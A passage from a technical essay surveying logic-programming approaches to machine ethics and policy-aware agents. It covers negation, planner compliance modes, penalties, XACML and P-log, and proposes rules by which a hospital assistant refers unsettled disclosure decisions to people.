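Every action is therefore either permissible or impermissible under every theory. The 2015 and 2017 programs both represent a negated fact with an ordinary function called `neg`, and neither applies strong negation to a verdict.

The framework's account of what is good can contain a similar default. If a designer defines good events by rights, an event that involves people is good in relation to a right unless the program records that it negates that right. Berreby and colleagues call this an "excluded middle". If the designer instead defines good events by the values they display, an event that displays neither a value nor its opposite is neither good nor bad.

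Their example shows how much can depend on that choice. A doctor compares three experimental treatments, each given to 100 patients. The table gives the outcomes, followed by each treatment's score when the good is helpfulness and when it is the right to life. The last column follows from the published rules:

| Treatment | Cured | Died | Unchanged | Score: helpfulness | Score: right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
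| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | +60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | +5 | +50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | +20 | +40 |

On the first account, act utilitarianism permits only gamma. On the second, it permits only alpha, the treatment that cures the fewest people, because each patient whom the treatment leaves unchanged adds a point. Nobody took those patients' lives, so the rule is at least accurate about them. But it would also add points for an event whose effect on people's lives nobody had recorded.

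The theories also disagree with one another. When the good is helpfulness, four of the eight permit beta and four forbid it. Gamma also splits them four to four, but into different groups. This would be a natural point to consult someone, but the framework only lists the verdicts, because Berreby and colleagues set out to model how actions are assessed and left open what an agent should do with the result.

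### Three statuses, still no question

A program can keep the third status and still not use it to defer. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply both negations to moral verdicts. Their agent, Robin Hood, derives that giving to Paul, who is poor, is moral, and that taxing Paul is not:

```
moralAction(robin_hood,give,paul)
-moralAction(robin_hood,tax,paul)
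```

Many other actions get neither literal. The agent then tests each action against six principles, which combine moral verdicts with what he wants and can do. The strictest requires an action to be possible, desired and moral, with no evidence that it is undesired or immoral. The agent looks for the highest-ranked principle that at least one action satisfies, and counts every action that satisfies it as rightful.

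With the published facts, the model's answer is to give to Paul. Stealing from the rich Prince John also satisfies three of the six principles, although the printed rules yield no moral verdict on it. Without Paul, stealing from Prince John, stealing from Peter and courting Marian would all satisfy the highest-ranked principle that any action met. Robin Hood wants to do all three, and the model would return all three as rightful. All eleven actions in the published results, including waiting, satisfy at least one principle, so the agent always has something it may do.

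The model is stricter about other agents. Its simplest form of judgment uses default negation:

```
blindJudgment(A,unethical,B) :- not blindJudgment(A,ethical,B),
                                agent(A), agent(B), done(B,_,_), A!=B.
```

Little John gives money to Peter, whom Robin Hood does not believe to be poor. Robin Hood has no moral objection to the gift, but he judges Little John unethical because he would have acted differently. When Robin Hood is given Little John's beliefs, under which Peter is poor and Paul is rich, he judges Little John ethical. Robin Hood lacked only a fact about Peter that Little John could have supplied, but he has no action for requesting it.

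The paper has one example of holding back. It returns to the murderer at the door and gives the householder a third option, refusing to answer. Refusing satisfies all three principles in that example, while lying and telling the truth each fail at least one, and a tie-breaking rule selects it. The agent therefore judges refusal by its principles, as it would any other action, and would have no reason to prefer refusing if those principles didn't cover it.

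### When a person decides

In several systems a person does settle hard cases, but usually before the agent meets them. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, propose a customer-service chatbot that learns ethical rules from examples. A trainer enters a customer's question, an answer and a judgment on the answer. A program called ILED then searches for rules that fit the examples so far. The first example is an unsupported claim that a product is a healthy way to lose weight, and from it the chatbot learns that every answer is unethical. The second is an acceptable answer with evidence behind it, which narrows the rule:

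```
unethical(V) :- answer(V), not_supportEvidence(V).
```

Despite its name, `not_supportEvidence` is an ordinary predicate, so the rule applies only if somebody has recorded that evidence is lacking. If a new answer makes a claim whose evidence nobody has checked, this rule does not flag it. A trainer could easily judge that answer, but the trainer takes part only in the training phase. The chatbot was more cautious after one example than after two. The researchers also restrict the learner to one conclusion, `unethical`, so the chatbot never learns a rule for when an answer is acceptable.

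Wright (2019), in *Answer Set Programming Rightful Machines*, makes a better case for having people settle conflicts in advance. Wright argues that a self-driving car should follow public law instead of anyone's private ethics, and that when two strict legal duties conflict, engineers have no authority to choose between them. The program therefore lists every reasonable ruling as a separate answer set, which exposes the conflict so that a legislature or court can qualify one of the duties. Of the proposals compared here, this one uses ambiguity most deliberately, and it specifies who has the authority to resolve it. But if a conflict is still unresolved when a car's brakes fail, a court has no time to rule. The method also helps only with conflicts, because a case that no law covers produces no competing rulings.

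In one early proposal, the robots of Bringsjord and his co-authors, mentioned at the start, are supposed to ask people for guidance during operation when their reasoning fails. The example that Dyoub and colleagues report has two patients, one on life support and one who needs expensive pain medication. The candidate ethical codes range from both ending the life support to obtain organs and delaying the medication, to doing neither. The researchers express the codes in a logic of obligation and query a theorem prover about each to decide which should govern the robots. Because the robots ask for guidance only as a fallback, conditions such as `not unjust(A)` and `not imp(theory,A)` would keep a robot from asking, as default negation did for the hospital assistant in Carl's case.

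The eldercare system EthEl, by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, can contact a person as one of its ordinary actions. If a patient refuses a dose of medicine, EthEl can remind the patient again, accept the refusal or notify an overseer such as a doctor. Dyoub and colleagues explain that the system weighs how far each action satisfies or violates several duties, and has learned from examples which action takes precedence. It notifies the overseer when the possible harm of a missed dose outweighs respect for the patient's choice, so the referral results from a verdict that someone else should know. This protects a patient in danger, whereas none of the answer-set programs above would contact anyone. It would not necessarily help with a case like Carl's, where the stakes may be modest and a norm is missing.

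### Modes of obedience

The planners built on Gelfond and Lobo's policy language AOPL distinguish an action that the policy permits from one it does not mention. In Meyer and Inclezan's APIA architecture, an agent pursues a goal, monitors its surroundings and revises its plan. A human controller chooses in advance how strictly the agent must follow the policy.

The two negations do this work directly. If the agent performs an action when `not permitted(a)` holds, its plan loses the status of strong compliance, and if `-permitted(a)` holds, it loses weak compliance as well. No later action restores either. The agent can avoid the loss by performing an accompanying "policy action", `ignore_not_permitted(a)` for the first kind and `ignore_neg_permitted(a)` for the second. A mode determines which of these the agent may use and whether it must keep their number to a minimum. That gives six modes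 for authorisations:

| Mode | Performs an action the policy does not mention | Performs a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| paranoid | never | never |
| cautious | if no fully permitted plan exists | never |
| subordinate | freely | never |
| best effort | if no fully permitted plan exists | if no better plan exists |
| subordinate when possible | freely | if no better plan exists |
| utilitarian | freely | freely |

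In one example, an agent called Alice sets out through an office to greet Bob. The policy permits greeting him if he is not busy, or if he is busy and she has knocked on his door. On the way, Alice sees that Bob has started work, so no rule now covers greeting him without knocking. A utilitarian Alice greets him anyway. A paranoid Alice drops her plan and makes a new one in which she knocks first. A best-effort Alice does the same because that plan is fully permitted, but if no such plan had been available, she would have greeted him without knocking.

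The paranoid mode comes closest to deferral. When no permitted plan exists, the agent counts the goal as futile and waits for its surroundings to change, without telling anybody why. Meyer and Inclezan leave communication between agents to future work, so Alice cannot ask Bob or a manager whether she may come in. The architecture could accommodate such a request, because the planner already looks for steps, such as knocking, that would turn an unmentioned action into a permitted one.

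The safeguards are weaker for ambiguous actions. In a later example, moving through a door is normally permitted, but moving into someone else's private office is normally forbidden. If neither default is preferred, the agent may choose non-deterministically which to apply. In an answer set where the permissive default applies, entering the office counts as permitted, so even a paranoid agent may go in.

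### Safe, normal and risky

Charles Harders and Inclezan replaced these modes in 2023 with three that rank whole plans. According to Tummala and Inclezan, the safe mode first maximises the percentage of explicitly permitted actions in a plan and then minimises its length. The normal mode reverses that order. Both rule out plans with non-compliant actions. The risky mode looks for the shortest plan and ignores the policy. The core of the safe mode is:

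```
#maximize {N@2 : p_sa(N)}.
#minimize {N@1 : l(N)}.
:- n_na(N), not N = 0.
:- n_no(N), not N = 0.
```

`p_sa` is the percentage of permitted actions, `l` is the plan's length, and the number after `@` sets the priority. The last two lines exclude plans that violate an authorisation or an obligation. No line excludes a plan for containing an unmentioned action, so the safe mode resembles APIA's cautious mode more than its paranoid one.

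Ranking by percentage can also favour plans padded with pointless steps. Suppose a goal requires one permitted step and one unmentioned step, so the shortest plan is 50 per cent permitted. Adding two pointless but permitted steps raises the figure to 75 per cent, and the safe mode ranks the longer plan higher even though the agent still performs the unmentioned action. APIA avoids this by counting the unmentioned actions, since padding does not reduce their number.

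Sean Glaze and Inclezan adapted the modes for a simulated mining robot in *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*. The robot moves around a grid of nine locations and collects gold, silver and iron. A controller can change its mode halfway through a plan. The printed code maximises these quantities, in order of priority:

| Priority | Safe | Normal | Risky |
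|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | subgoals completed | subgoals completed | subgoals completed |
| 2 | percentage permitted | waiting steps | waiting steps |
| 3 | percentage unmentioned | percentage unmentioned | – |
| 4 | waiting steps | percentage permitted | – |

Plans have a fixed number of time steps and the robot waits only when it has finished, so more waiting means a shorter plan. The safe column matches the definition of the safe mode, but the normal column doesn't match the definition of the normal mode. Glaze and Inclezan define the normal mode as one that prefers shorter plans and then explicitly permitted actions, but the code ranks unmentioned actions above permitted ones. Suppose a hospital wants someone in the family to know the test result and the assistant can tell either Ana or Carl. Both plans take one step, so length doesn't decide between them. An assistant using the normal mode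 as printed would tell Carl, whom the policy doesn't mention, rather than Ana, whom the patient named.

The slip does not affect the mining example, because that policy grants no permissions. Its rules are all obligations to refrain, for instance from collecting silver before gold. No authorisation therefore covers any step of any plan, so the order of the two percentages makes no difference. In the main scenario, the safe robot needs 14 steps, the normal robot 12 and the risky robot 7. The safe robot detours around medium- and high-risk locations, the normal robot avoids only the high-risk ones, and the risky robot also collects the ores in the wrong order. These numbers measure the extra steps needed to obey prohibitions, not how the modes treat a missing norm.

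The robot can move, collect and wait. In one scenario the silver lies in a medium-risk location, so a safe robot collects the gold next to it and then waits indefinitely. A controller who notices can switch it to the normal mode, but the robot does not report that it has stopped, and Glaze and Inclezan deliberately gave it no knowledge that its mode might change. It also stops only because a rule blocks its way, and it carries on when no rule applies.

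### No rule, no penalty

The risky mode treats all violations alike, so an agent in a hurry has no more reason to avoid speeding past pedestrians than to avoid driving slightly over the limit. Tummala and Inclezan therefore attach penalty points to individual rules. An agent incurs a penalty when it performs a forbidden action, omits a required one or performs one from which it must refrain. In the first case, the planner finds a policy rule in force at that moment that forbids the action and adds that rule's points. The other two cases also require a rule in force, so an action that no rule covers cannot incur a penalty.

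Two new planning modes replace the old ones. The emergency mode minimises travel time first and penalties second, and the ordinary mode does the reverse. On one route through a simulated town, the emergency plan takes 30 units of time and incurs 15 penalty points, while the ordinary plan takes 67 units and incurs none. To protect people, the researchers give rules about pedestrians and school buses a much higher penalty, such as 50 points, and exclude any plan that incurs it.

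Neither mode checks whether an action is explicitly permitted. Under the old safe mode, an assistant that could tell Ana or Carl would choose Ana. Under the penalty modes, the two plans rank equally because they take the same time and break no rule. The policy language still has three statuses, but the planner now distinguishes only violations from everything else. Adding an action for asking would not change this by itself. Asking takes time and the unmentioned action carries no penalty, so an optimising planner would skip the question.

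*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) uses penalties to explain a hospital's nursing rota. Two of the rota's twenty policies concern staffing and days off, and the other eighteen record individual nurses' preferences. Leaving a shift short-staffed adds a penalty of five points plus the number of missing nurses, and breaking any other policy adds three. For every nurse and every possible shift, a rule requires either `assigned` or its strong negation, `-assigned`, so again no assignment is left undecided.

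Zelda has asked for day shifts and for days off that begin on a Saturday, and she gets both. No policy describes Howard's preferences, so the program can give him a mixture of early mornings, evenings and nights without incurring a penalty. Howard may not mind, or nobody may have asked him, and the program has no rule for finding out which is true.

The program explains a decision by forcing the opposite one and reporting which policies the resulting rota breaks. When a user asks why Howard did not get the day shift on 8 February, the answer is that Yanni would then have lost the day shift she prefers. The explanation is accurate, but it lists only broken policies, so it cannot show that there is no policy about Howard.

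### What the evaluations measured

The ethical reasoners come with worked examples, such as the murderer at the door, the trolley and Robin Hood. The chatbot's learning program ran on a small set of invented conversations, and Dyoub and colleagues left tests in real chats to future work. APIA has four examples set in Alice's office. The later planning studies report measurements:

| Study | Test | Result |
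|---|---|---|
| Glaze and Inclezan | 14 scenarios with rooms and locked doors, ten runs each | about 7 to 10 seconds per plan, 13 to 16 with one change of mode |
| Tummala and Inclezan | the same 14 room scenarios | under 0.5 seconds, against 2.3 to 3.4 for the 2023 planner |
| Tummala and Inclezan | 13 traffic scenarios | 3.6 to 18.6 seconds, against 0.6 to 1.8 for the 2023 planner |
| Merhout and Inclezan | 12 people, two explanations of the rota | 75 per cent understood each explanation at first reading |

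Glaze and Inclezan also timed ten mining scenarios and asked six people to rate the program's interface. The ratings ranged from 3.6 out of 5 for appearance to 5 for ease of changing modes.

The traffic study comes closest to measuring how well an agent behaves. In six of the 13 scenarios, the new emergency plan was longer than the old risky one because the car stopped for pedestrians or a school bus. In one, the old planner reached its destination in two steps by driving on while people were crossing. The comparison shows that penalties improved how the car treats violations, but it does not test situations the rules omit, such as an injured cyclist lying in the road.

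None of these evaluations tested how well an agent defers to a person. They include no case in which the correct outcome is to ask someone a question, and none of the planners has an action for asking. A test would need cases that people had already sorted into those an agent should decide and those it should refer. Researchers could then count the questions it failed to ask and the ones it asked needlessly. The rota survey gives a small hint of what people miss when a program fills a gap without comment. Three of the 12 participants wanted more information about Zelda's schedule, and five wanted more about Howard's.

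## Rules that send an unsettled action to a human

An answer set is a set of literals and does not list what is unknown. The semantics allows an answer set with neither `p` nor `-p`, so even if a planner had an action for asking, nothing would trigger it.

A small program by Baral, Gelfond and Rushton (2009), in *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets*, shows what else is needed. It states `p(a)` and `-p(b)`, gives no reason to believe either `p(c)` or `-p(c)`, and contains this rule:

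```
q(c) :- not p(c), not -p(c).
```

The answer set contains `q(c)` only because of this rule, and the programmer decides what `q` stands for. It could mean that someone should look into c, or that c is harmless and the agent may proceed. Berreby and colleagues used the same pair of conditions in the second sense, in their rule about indifferent acts. Even a literal named `ask(carl)` has no effect until other software reads it and sends somebody a message.

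### Ask, wait, fall back

The hospital can extend the arrangement described earlier, in which a first program derives verdicts from the records and the policy, and a script passes those that hold in every answer set to a second program. The second program begins with asking:

```
unsettled(R) :- relative(R), not known_permitted(R), not known_forbidden(R).
sent(R)      :- sent_at(R,T).
ask(R)       :- unsettled(R), not sent(R).
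disclose(R)  :- known_permitted(R).
```

The fact `sent_at(R,T)` records that the hospital sent a question about R at time T, so the assistant asks only once.

With these rules the assistant will not tell Carl, because `disclose` requires a known permission. Other software may still reveal the result, such as a mailing rule that sends the next of kin a letter after every test. The second stage therefore gives waiting a name, so that other rules can depend on it:

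```
hold(R)   :- unsettled(R).
letter(R) :- next_of_kin(R), not known_forbidden(R), not hold(R).
```

If nobody answers, Carl stays on hold for ever, which amounts to a refusal that nobody decided on. The third stage adds a time limit and a stated fallback, and replaces the `hold` rule:

```
expired(R)  :- sent_at(R,T), limit(R,L), now(N), N >= T + L.
hold(R)     :- unsettled(R), not expired(R).
fallback(R) :- unsettled(R), expired(R).
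silent(R)   :- fallback(R).
```

The mailing rule now needs the extra condition `not silent(R)`. Without it, the letter would go out as soon as the time limit passed.

Suppose Carl calls at 10.00 and the limit is four hours:

| Time | What has happened | Derived for Carl |
|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | Carl calls | `ask`, `hold` |
| 10.30 | the question went out at 10.00 | `hold` |
| 14.00 | nobody has answered | `fallback`, `silent` |
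| 14.20 | the patient consents | `disclose` |

The answer at 14.20 goes into the first program's records as `consented(carl)`. Telling Carl is then permitted, so the program no longer derives `unsettled(carl)` or the fallback that depends on it. The hospital must not record the fallback as a refusal, because the program would then treat the hospital's failure to reach the patient as the patient's decision the next time Carl calls.

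The last line of the program is a closed-world assumption again, but it now applies only after the hospital has tried to find out.

### Whom to ask

The `ask` rule does not name anyone, and the right person depends on what is missing:

| Gap | Example | Who can close it | What the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fact | Dina's form is illegible | the nurse who took the form, or the patient | the record |
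| a norm | the patient never mentioned Carl and is now unconscious | the policy's author | the rules |
| a ranking of norms | the patient refused Ben, but a court ordered disclosure | someone with authority over both norms, such as a judge | which rule yields |

Sending the question to the wrong person does harm. A clerk who gets a question about a missing norm may well make one up. A policy committee that hears about Dina may draft a rule for illegible forms when the patient could have ticked the box again.

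The statuses do not show why an action is unsettled. Telling Dina is ambiguous because a fact is missing, while the colonel's command was ambiguous because two defaults conflicted. The hospital can tell these cases apart by running the solver on the records alone, without the rules about permission. Dina's record already has two answer sets, so the uncertainty is in the record. The colonel's facts have only one, and the second appears when the policy is added. If an action might be ambiguous for both reasons, the hospital can run the policy once for each answer set of the records. Any run that is still ambiguous contains a conflict between norms.

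For an underspecified action like telling Carl, the hospital needs the list proposed earlier of relatives whom staff have discussed with the patient:

```
route(R,ward_clerk)    :- ask(R), discussed(R).
route(R,patient)       :- ask(R), not discussed(R), patient_able.
route(R,policy_office) :- ask(R), not discussed(R), not patient_able.
```

The third rule also applies when nobody has recorded whether the patient is well enough, so the assistant does not disturb a patient whose condition it has no information about.

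The policy office is unlikely to answer at two in the morning, and it should not rush a general rule for one waiting caller. A hospital could let the duty manager rule on Carl's case at night and leave the general rule to the policy office. The hospital should then record the manager's decision as a ruling about Carl, not as the patient's consent.

If contradictory norms leave the first program without an answer set, the script should report the contradiction itself.

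### Finding out and deciding

Planning researchers use the situation calculus to describe precisely the actions by which an agent finds something out. In this logic, a situation is the history of actions so far, and the truth of a statement can change from one situation to the next. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) traces this account to Robert Moore, who treated the situations that an agent cannot rule out as alternatives to the actual one. The agent knows whatever is true in all of them. Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque then added knowledge-producing actions, such as looking or measuring, which leave the world unchanged and remove the alternatives that conflict with what the agent observes.

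Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues apply this to ethical choices in *Epistemic reasoning for machine ethics with situation calculus*. In their example, a car cannot stop before it hits a pedestrian, but it can swerve into a side road. Two other people are crossing the side road, and the car has no information about them. As far as it knows, the side road may be empty, in which case swerving kills nobody, or occupied, in which case swerving is worse than going straight. If the car looks left first, it can rule out an empty road, and it then knows that going straight kills fewer people. The car uses the same reasoning to decide whether to look and how to steer, so an agent of this kind does not need a separate rule for when to inquire.

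Asking the nurse about Dina's form works in much the same way, since the patient either consented or refused and the nurse's answer removes one alternative. Asking does not work for Carl if the patient never made a decision, because the policy then does not cover him in any alternative.

A question can also create a duty. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, model actions that put the agent who performs them under an obligation. Their example is an agent that unlocks a door and must then get it locked again. They contrast this with a knowledge-producing action, which only reveals whether a statement is true. An obligation-producing action requires a particular statement to become true, and the obligation persists through later situations until something explicitly stops it. If the assistant tells Carl that it will find out, it plausibly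 owes him a reply. That duty should continue after the four-hour limit ends the waiting, so the assistant should call him back if the patient consents at 14.20.

### Permission to ask

Scherl and Levesque require each action to affect either the world or the agent's knowledge, but not both. Asking a patient a question does both. It may wake him, and it reveals to him that Carl has been making inquiries. If the two are estranged, that alone may distress him, and a second or third question may feel like pressure to agree. Asking Carl's sister could be worse, because it would reveal that there has been a test. If a programmer models asking as an action that only produces knowledge, the model omits these effects, and a planner will treat questions as harmless. The programmer can fix this within the formalism by splitting the question into two actions, one that disturbs the patient and one that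 yields the answer.

Asking therefore needs a permission of its own, and that permission can be unsettled too. If the assistant had to ask whether it may ask the patient, it would need permission for that question as well. The hospital can stop this regress with one explicit grant:

```
permitted(consult(ward_sister,R)) :- relative(R).
```

The ward sister already has access to the result, so consulting her discloses little, and she can judge whether to wake the patient.

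Telling a caller to wait also reveals information. If the assistant tells Carl that it is checking but tells Ben that it cannot help, Ben can compare replies with Carl and infer that the patient refused him. The hospital could give both men the same neutral reply and ring Carl later. That protects the patient's choice about Ben but leaves Carl uncertain for a few hours. The program should still distinguish the two cases internally, even if the callers hear the same words.

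### When waiting breaks a rule

Delay is not always the cautious choice. Limarga, Song and colleagues, in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, describe a robot in a burning office building. It can evacuate the employees, put out the fire or call the fire department, in any order. Employees will be injured unless it evacuates them immediately. When the designers put safety first, the utilitarian principle permits five plans:

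- evacuate
- evacuate, call
- evacuate, call, extinguish
- evacuate, extinguish
- evacuate, extinguish, call

Every plan that begins with the call is impermissible. The call is optional, since two of the five plans leave it out. The principle of avoiding harm gives the same five plans if only injuries count as harm. If fire damage counts equally, it permits no plan, because evacuating first lets the building burn and extinguishing first lets people get hurt. A robot restricted to permissible plans could then not even call for help. This is a good reason to keep escalation out of the options that an ethical principle can reject.

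The hospital assistant could face a similar problem. Suppose Carl rings because the patient has collapsed at home, and the ambulance crew there needs the result of a blood-clotting test before giving a drug. The four-hour wait could kill the patient, and so could the fallback of staying silent, because either way the crew would not get the result in time. But telling the crew and telling Carl are separate actions. If the policy permits disclosure to clinicians who are treating the patient, the assistant can verify the crew's identity, give them the result, and ask about Carl afterwards. The robot's permitted plans also put the urgent duty before the call.

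Sometimes an action is both urgent and unsettled. In the earlier example, the hospital must inform Carl, the next of kin, of a move to intensive care, but no rule settles whether it may. The `unsettled` rule still applies to him, because the duty to inform him does not establish permission to do so.

The assistant can ask the policy's author, or a doctor who can speak for the hospital, whether this duty applies without consent. The time limit has to end before the deadline for informing Carl, and the fallback has to take account of the duty:

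```
tell_by_duty(R) :- fallback(R), known_duty(R).
silent(R)       :- fallback(R), not known_duty(R).
```

These two lines replace the earlier rule for `silent`. If nobody answers, staying silent violates a stated rule, but telling Carl does not. Disclosure is irreversible, and the patient might have objected. These are reasons to try hard to reach someone before the deadline, but they don't justify staying silent in violation of an explicit duty.

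If the duty applies at once, the hospital can set the limit to zero. The assistant then still sends the question but acts without waiting for a reply. Callers could exploit this by inventing emergencies, so `known_duty` should depend on something the hospital can check.

### Six hours of questions

The three statuses do not indicate how much an answer matters. If it is unsettled whether Carl may hear the result of a genetic test and whether he may know which ward the patient is on, the `ask` rule sends both questions to a person.

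As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the assistant receives 1,000 requests a day, 12 per cent of them are unsettled, and each takes a member of staff three minutes:

1,000 × 0.12 × 3 minutes = 360 minutes = 6 hours

That is most of one person's working day. The hospital can reduce it by looking for questions with a common cause. If half of the 120 requests arise from the same missing norm, one new rule from the policy's author saves three hours every day, whereas a patient's answer settles only that patient's case. Some questions will remain, and the hospital needs a way to decide which are worth asking.

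Decision theory offers a simple test. Let p be the probability that the patient would want Carl to know, d the harm of telling him if the patient would not, w the harm of withholding the result if the patient would, and c the cost of asking. Assume that the answer is prompt and correct. Without asking, the assistant's expected harm is (1 − p)d if it tells Carl and pw if it does not. Asking is worthwhile when it costs less than the better of these:

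ask ⇔ c < min((1 − p)d, pw)

With d = 20, w = 4 and c = 1, the assistant should ask if p is between 0.25 and 0.95. If the request is only about the ward and d falls to 0.5, asking is never worthwhile. Answer sets contain none of these quantities, so the test can give different results for two actions with the same status.

### Degrees of belief in P-log

Baral and colleagues designed the language P-log to supply the missing probabilities. It keeps the rules of answer-set programming and adds random attributes, whose possible values generate the answer sets. A program can also specify how probable each value is. Each answer set then has a probability, and the probability of a statement is the sum of the probabilities of the answer sets that contain it. Values without a specified probability share the remainder equally. For example, if an attribute can be 1, 2 or 3 and the program gives 1 a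 probability of one half, then 2 and 3 get a quarter each.

Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira use P-log in *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty* to model a trolley problem in which the five people on the track may escape. Each gets help from the others with probability 0.6. Those who get help die with probability 0.4, and the rest die for certain. Each person's chance of dying is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and the chance that all five die is 0.64⁵, or about 0.107. The program multiplies this by five, giving about 0.54, and compares it with the one certain death from throwing the switch. Since 0.54 is less than 1, it does not throw the switch. If those who get help die with probability 0.6 instead, the chance that all five die rises to 0.254, and the program throws the switch. The choice changes when the chance that all five die passes one fifth.

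The example shows how a probability can determine a choice, but its calculation counts only the outcome in which all five people die. The expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2 even in the first version, so a program that counted every death would throw the switch in both versions.

Their second example comes closer to escalation. A man has fallen from a bridge to his death, and a court must decide whether Ian pushed him intentionally. Ian may have bumped into him by accident if he was running or the bridge was slippery. The program returns "guilty" if the probability of an intentional push exceeds 0.95, "not guilty" if it is below 0.6, and no verdict in between. The third row below follows from the published probabilities, and the fourth corrects a printed 0.79:

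| What the court knows | Probability of intent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ian was running and the bridge was slippery | 0.05 | not guilty |
| the bridge was slippery | 0.29 | not guilty |
| nothing about either | 0.597 | not guilty |
| the bridge was not slippery | 0.80 | none |
| Ian was not running and the bridge was not slippery | 0.97 | guilty |

Han and colleagues interpret the missing verdict as a need for more evidence. The program has no rule that requests any, so "no verdict" has the same limitation as "unknown". In the third row, with no evidence about Ian or the bridge, the program acquits by a margin of 0.003, and it reaches the undecided range only once evidence is added. An acquittal is right for a court, where the prosecution has to prove its case, but an assistant with the same thresholds would give a firm answer about the people it had the least evidence about.

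Dividing the probabilities equally causes similar trouble for Carl. If his attribute has the two values "consented" and "refused", and nobody supplies a figure, consent gets a probability of one half, and the assistant should ask under the test above. If a programmer replaces "refused" with four reasons for refusing, consent gets one fifth. That is below 0.25, so the assistant withholds the result without asking, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient.

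Using p to decide is also open to a moral objection. With p at 0.97, staff following the test would tell Carl at once, but a confident prediction that the patient would consent is not consent. And if the patient has never thought about Carl, it may be unclear what p measures. The hospital can avoid both problems by using the estimates only to rank its questions, so that staff see the most consequential ones first, while the rules still determine permission. For minor matters, such as which ward a patient is on, the policy's author could adopt a default so that no one has to be asked.

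### Four decisions and two outcomes in XACML

Access-control software, which decides who may open a file or a medical record, routinely has to handle unsettled requests. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) is a widely used standard for this software. It separates the component that evaluates the policy from the one that enforces the result. The evaluating component returns one of four values. Permit and Deny are verdicts, NotApplicable means no policy covers the request, and Indeterminate means an error or missing information prevented a decision. A draft successor, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), keeps these four values.

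Kencana Ramli, Nielson and Nielson (2012), in *XACML 3.0 in Answer Set Programming*, translate XACML policies into logic programs and prove that each translation has exactly one answer set, which matches their formal account of the standard. Their programs use default negation but not strong negation. They still distinguish an unsettled request from a denied one because each decision, including "not applicable", is a value that a rule has to derive. Before deployment, an administrator can also use the translation to search for requests that the policies don't cover.

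What happens to the four values depends on the enforcement component. Suppose the hospital writes one XACML rule that permits disclosure after a consent and another that denies it after a refusal, and the system reports an error when it tries to read Dina's form:

| Relative | Decision | Basic setting | Deny-biased | Permit-biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Permit | allow | allow | allow |
| Ben | Deny | refuse | refuse | refuse |
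| Carl | NotApplicable | undefined | refuse | allow |
| Dina | Indeterminate | undefined | refuse | allow |

The last two columns reproduce the disagreement over Carl between the hospital's first two programs. OASIS notes that both biased settings allow other steps, such as consulting another decision component or submitting a revised request, but does not require any. It recommends a general Deny policy so that NotApplicable never arises, and warns that treating NotApplicable as Permit can let people in because of a difference in spelling. This is sensible for a file server, because a refused employee can usually request access later and the software has to answer too many requests for a person to review each one.

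Some information is lost even before enforcement. While combining rules, the decision component distinguishes an Indeterminate that could only have become Permit from one that could only have become Deny. This is close to the difference between Emil and Fay, since some answer sets permit the assistant to tell Emil and some forbid it to tell Fay. But the final response contains only a plain Indeterminate. A conflict between norms may not appear at all, because the policy's author chooses how verdicts are combined. If Ben's record contains both a consent and a refusal, "permit-overrides" returns Permit and "deny-overrides" returns Deny.

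A missing fact can also look like a missing norm, because a missing attribute counts by default as an empty list. A rule that checks it for a consent finds no match and does not apply. The author has to mark the attribute as one that must be present before the decision component can return Indeterminate with a code for missing information and name the attributes it needs. The enforcement component can then supply them and try again. To prevent an endless exchange, the decision component may not request an attribute that the previous request already contained. This mechanism is the standard's nearest equivalent to the hospital's `ask` rule, but it works only for missing facts.

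The hospital might want its policy to include an instruction to notify the ward sister when a norm is missing. XACML has such instructions, called obligations, but the decision component never returns them with NotApplicable or Indeterminate. The hospital can work around this by listing its rules in order, applying the first that fits, and ending with a rule that denies everyone else and carries the instruction. Carl's request then returns Deny with the instruction, while Ben's does not return the instruction. Dina's request never reaches the last rule, because an earlier rule returns Indeterminate and ends the evaluation, so the hospital would have to program the question about her into the enforcement component.

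## How a program can reach a verdict it should have left open

The `ask` rule responds to a missing verdict, so it has nothing to respond to when a program derives a verdict from a missing fact. Suppose the hospital adds a rule for patients who are too ill to say whom they want informed. The next of kin may have the result unless the two are estranged:

```
permitted(tell(R)) :- next_of_kin(R), not estranged(R).
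ask(R) :- relative(R), not K permitted(tell(R)), not K -permitted(tell(R)).

relative(carl).   next_of_kin(carl).
```

Carl and the patient have not spoken for nine years, but nobody at the hospital knows this. Nothing supports `estranged(carl)`, so `not estranged(carl)` is true and the program's only answer set contains `permitted(tell(carl))`. The permission holds in every answer set, so `ask(carl)` does not follow. Any later rule treats Carl's permission the same as Ana's, which came from a signed form.

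The assistant gives the result to an estranged relative when nobody has recorded the estrangement, because the rule then applies. If a nurse has recorded it, the rule does not apply, no other rule supplies a verdict, and the assistant asks about the relative.

Strong negation on the verdict separates a derived prohibition from a missing one, but it cannot prevent this mistake, which happens earlier, in a condition of the rule that grants permission. Inclezan's policy analysis would not catch the mistake either, because somebody must first enter the estrangement as true or false.

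### Repairing the condition

The simplest repair is to require evidence that the two are not estranged:

```
permitted(tell(R)) :- next_of_kin(R), -estranged(R).
```

The record contains no such evidence for Carl, so the answer set contains `ask(carl)` and no permission.

Keeping the original rule and putting K or M after its `not` changes nothing. The program has one belief set, which does not contain `estranged(carl)`, so `not K estranged(carl)` and `not M estranged(carl)` are both true. The operators compare the possibilities that a program represents, and this program represents only one.

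A further line creates the missing possibility:

```
estranged(R) or -estranged(R) :- next_of_kin(R).
```

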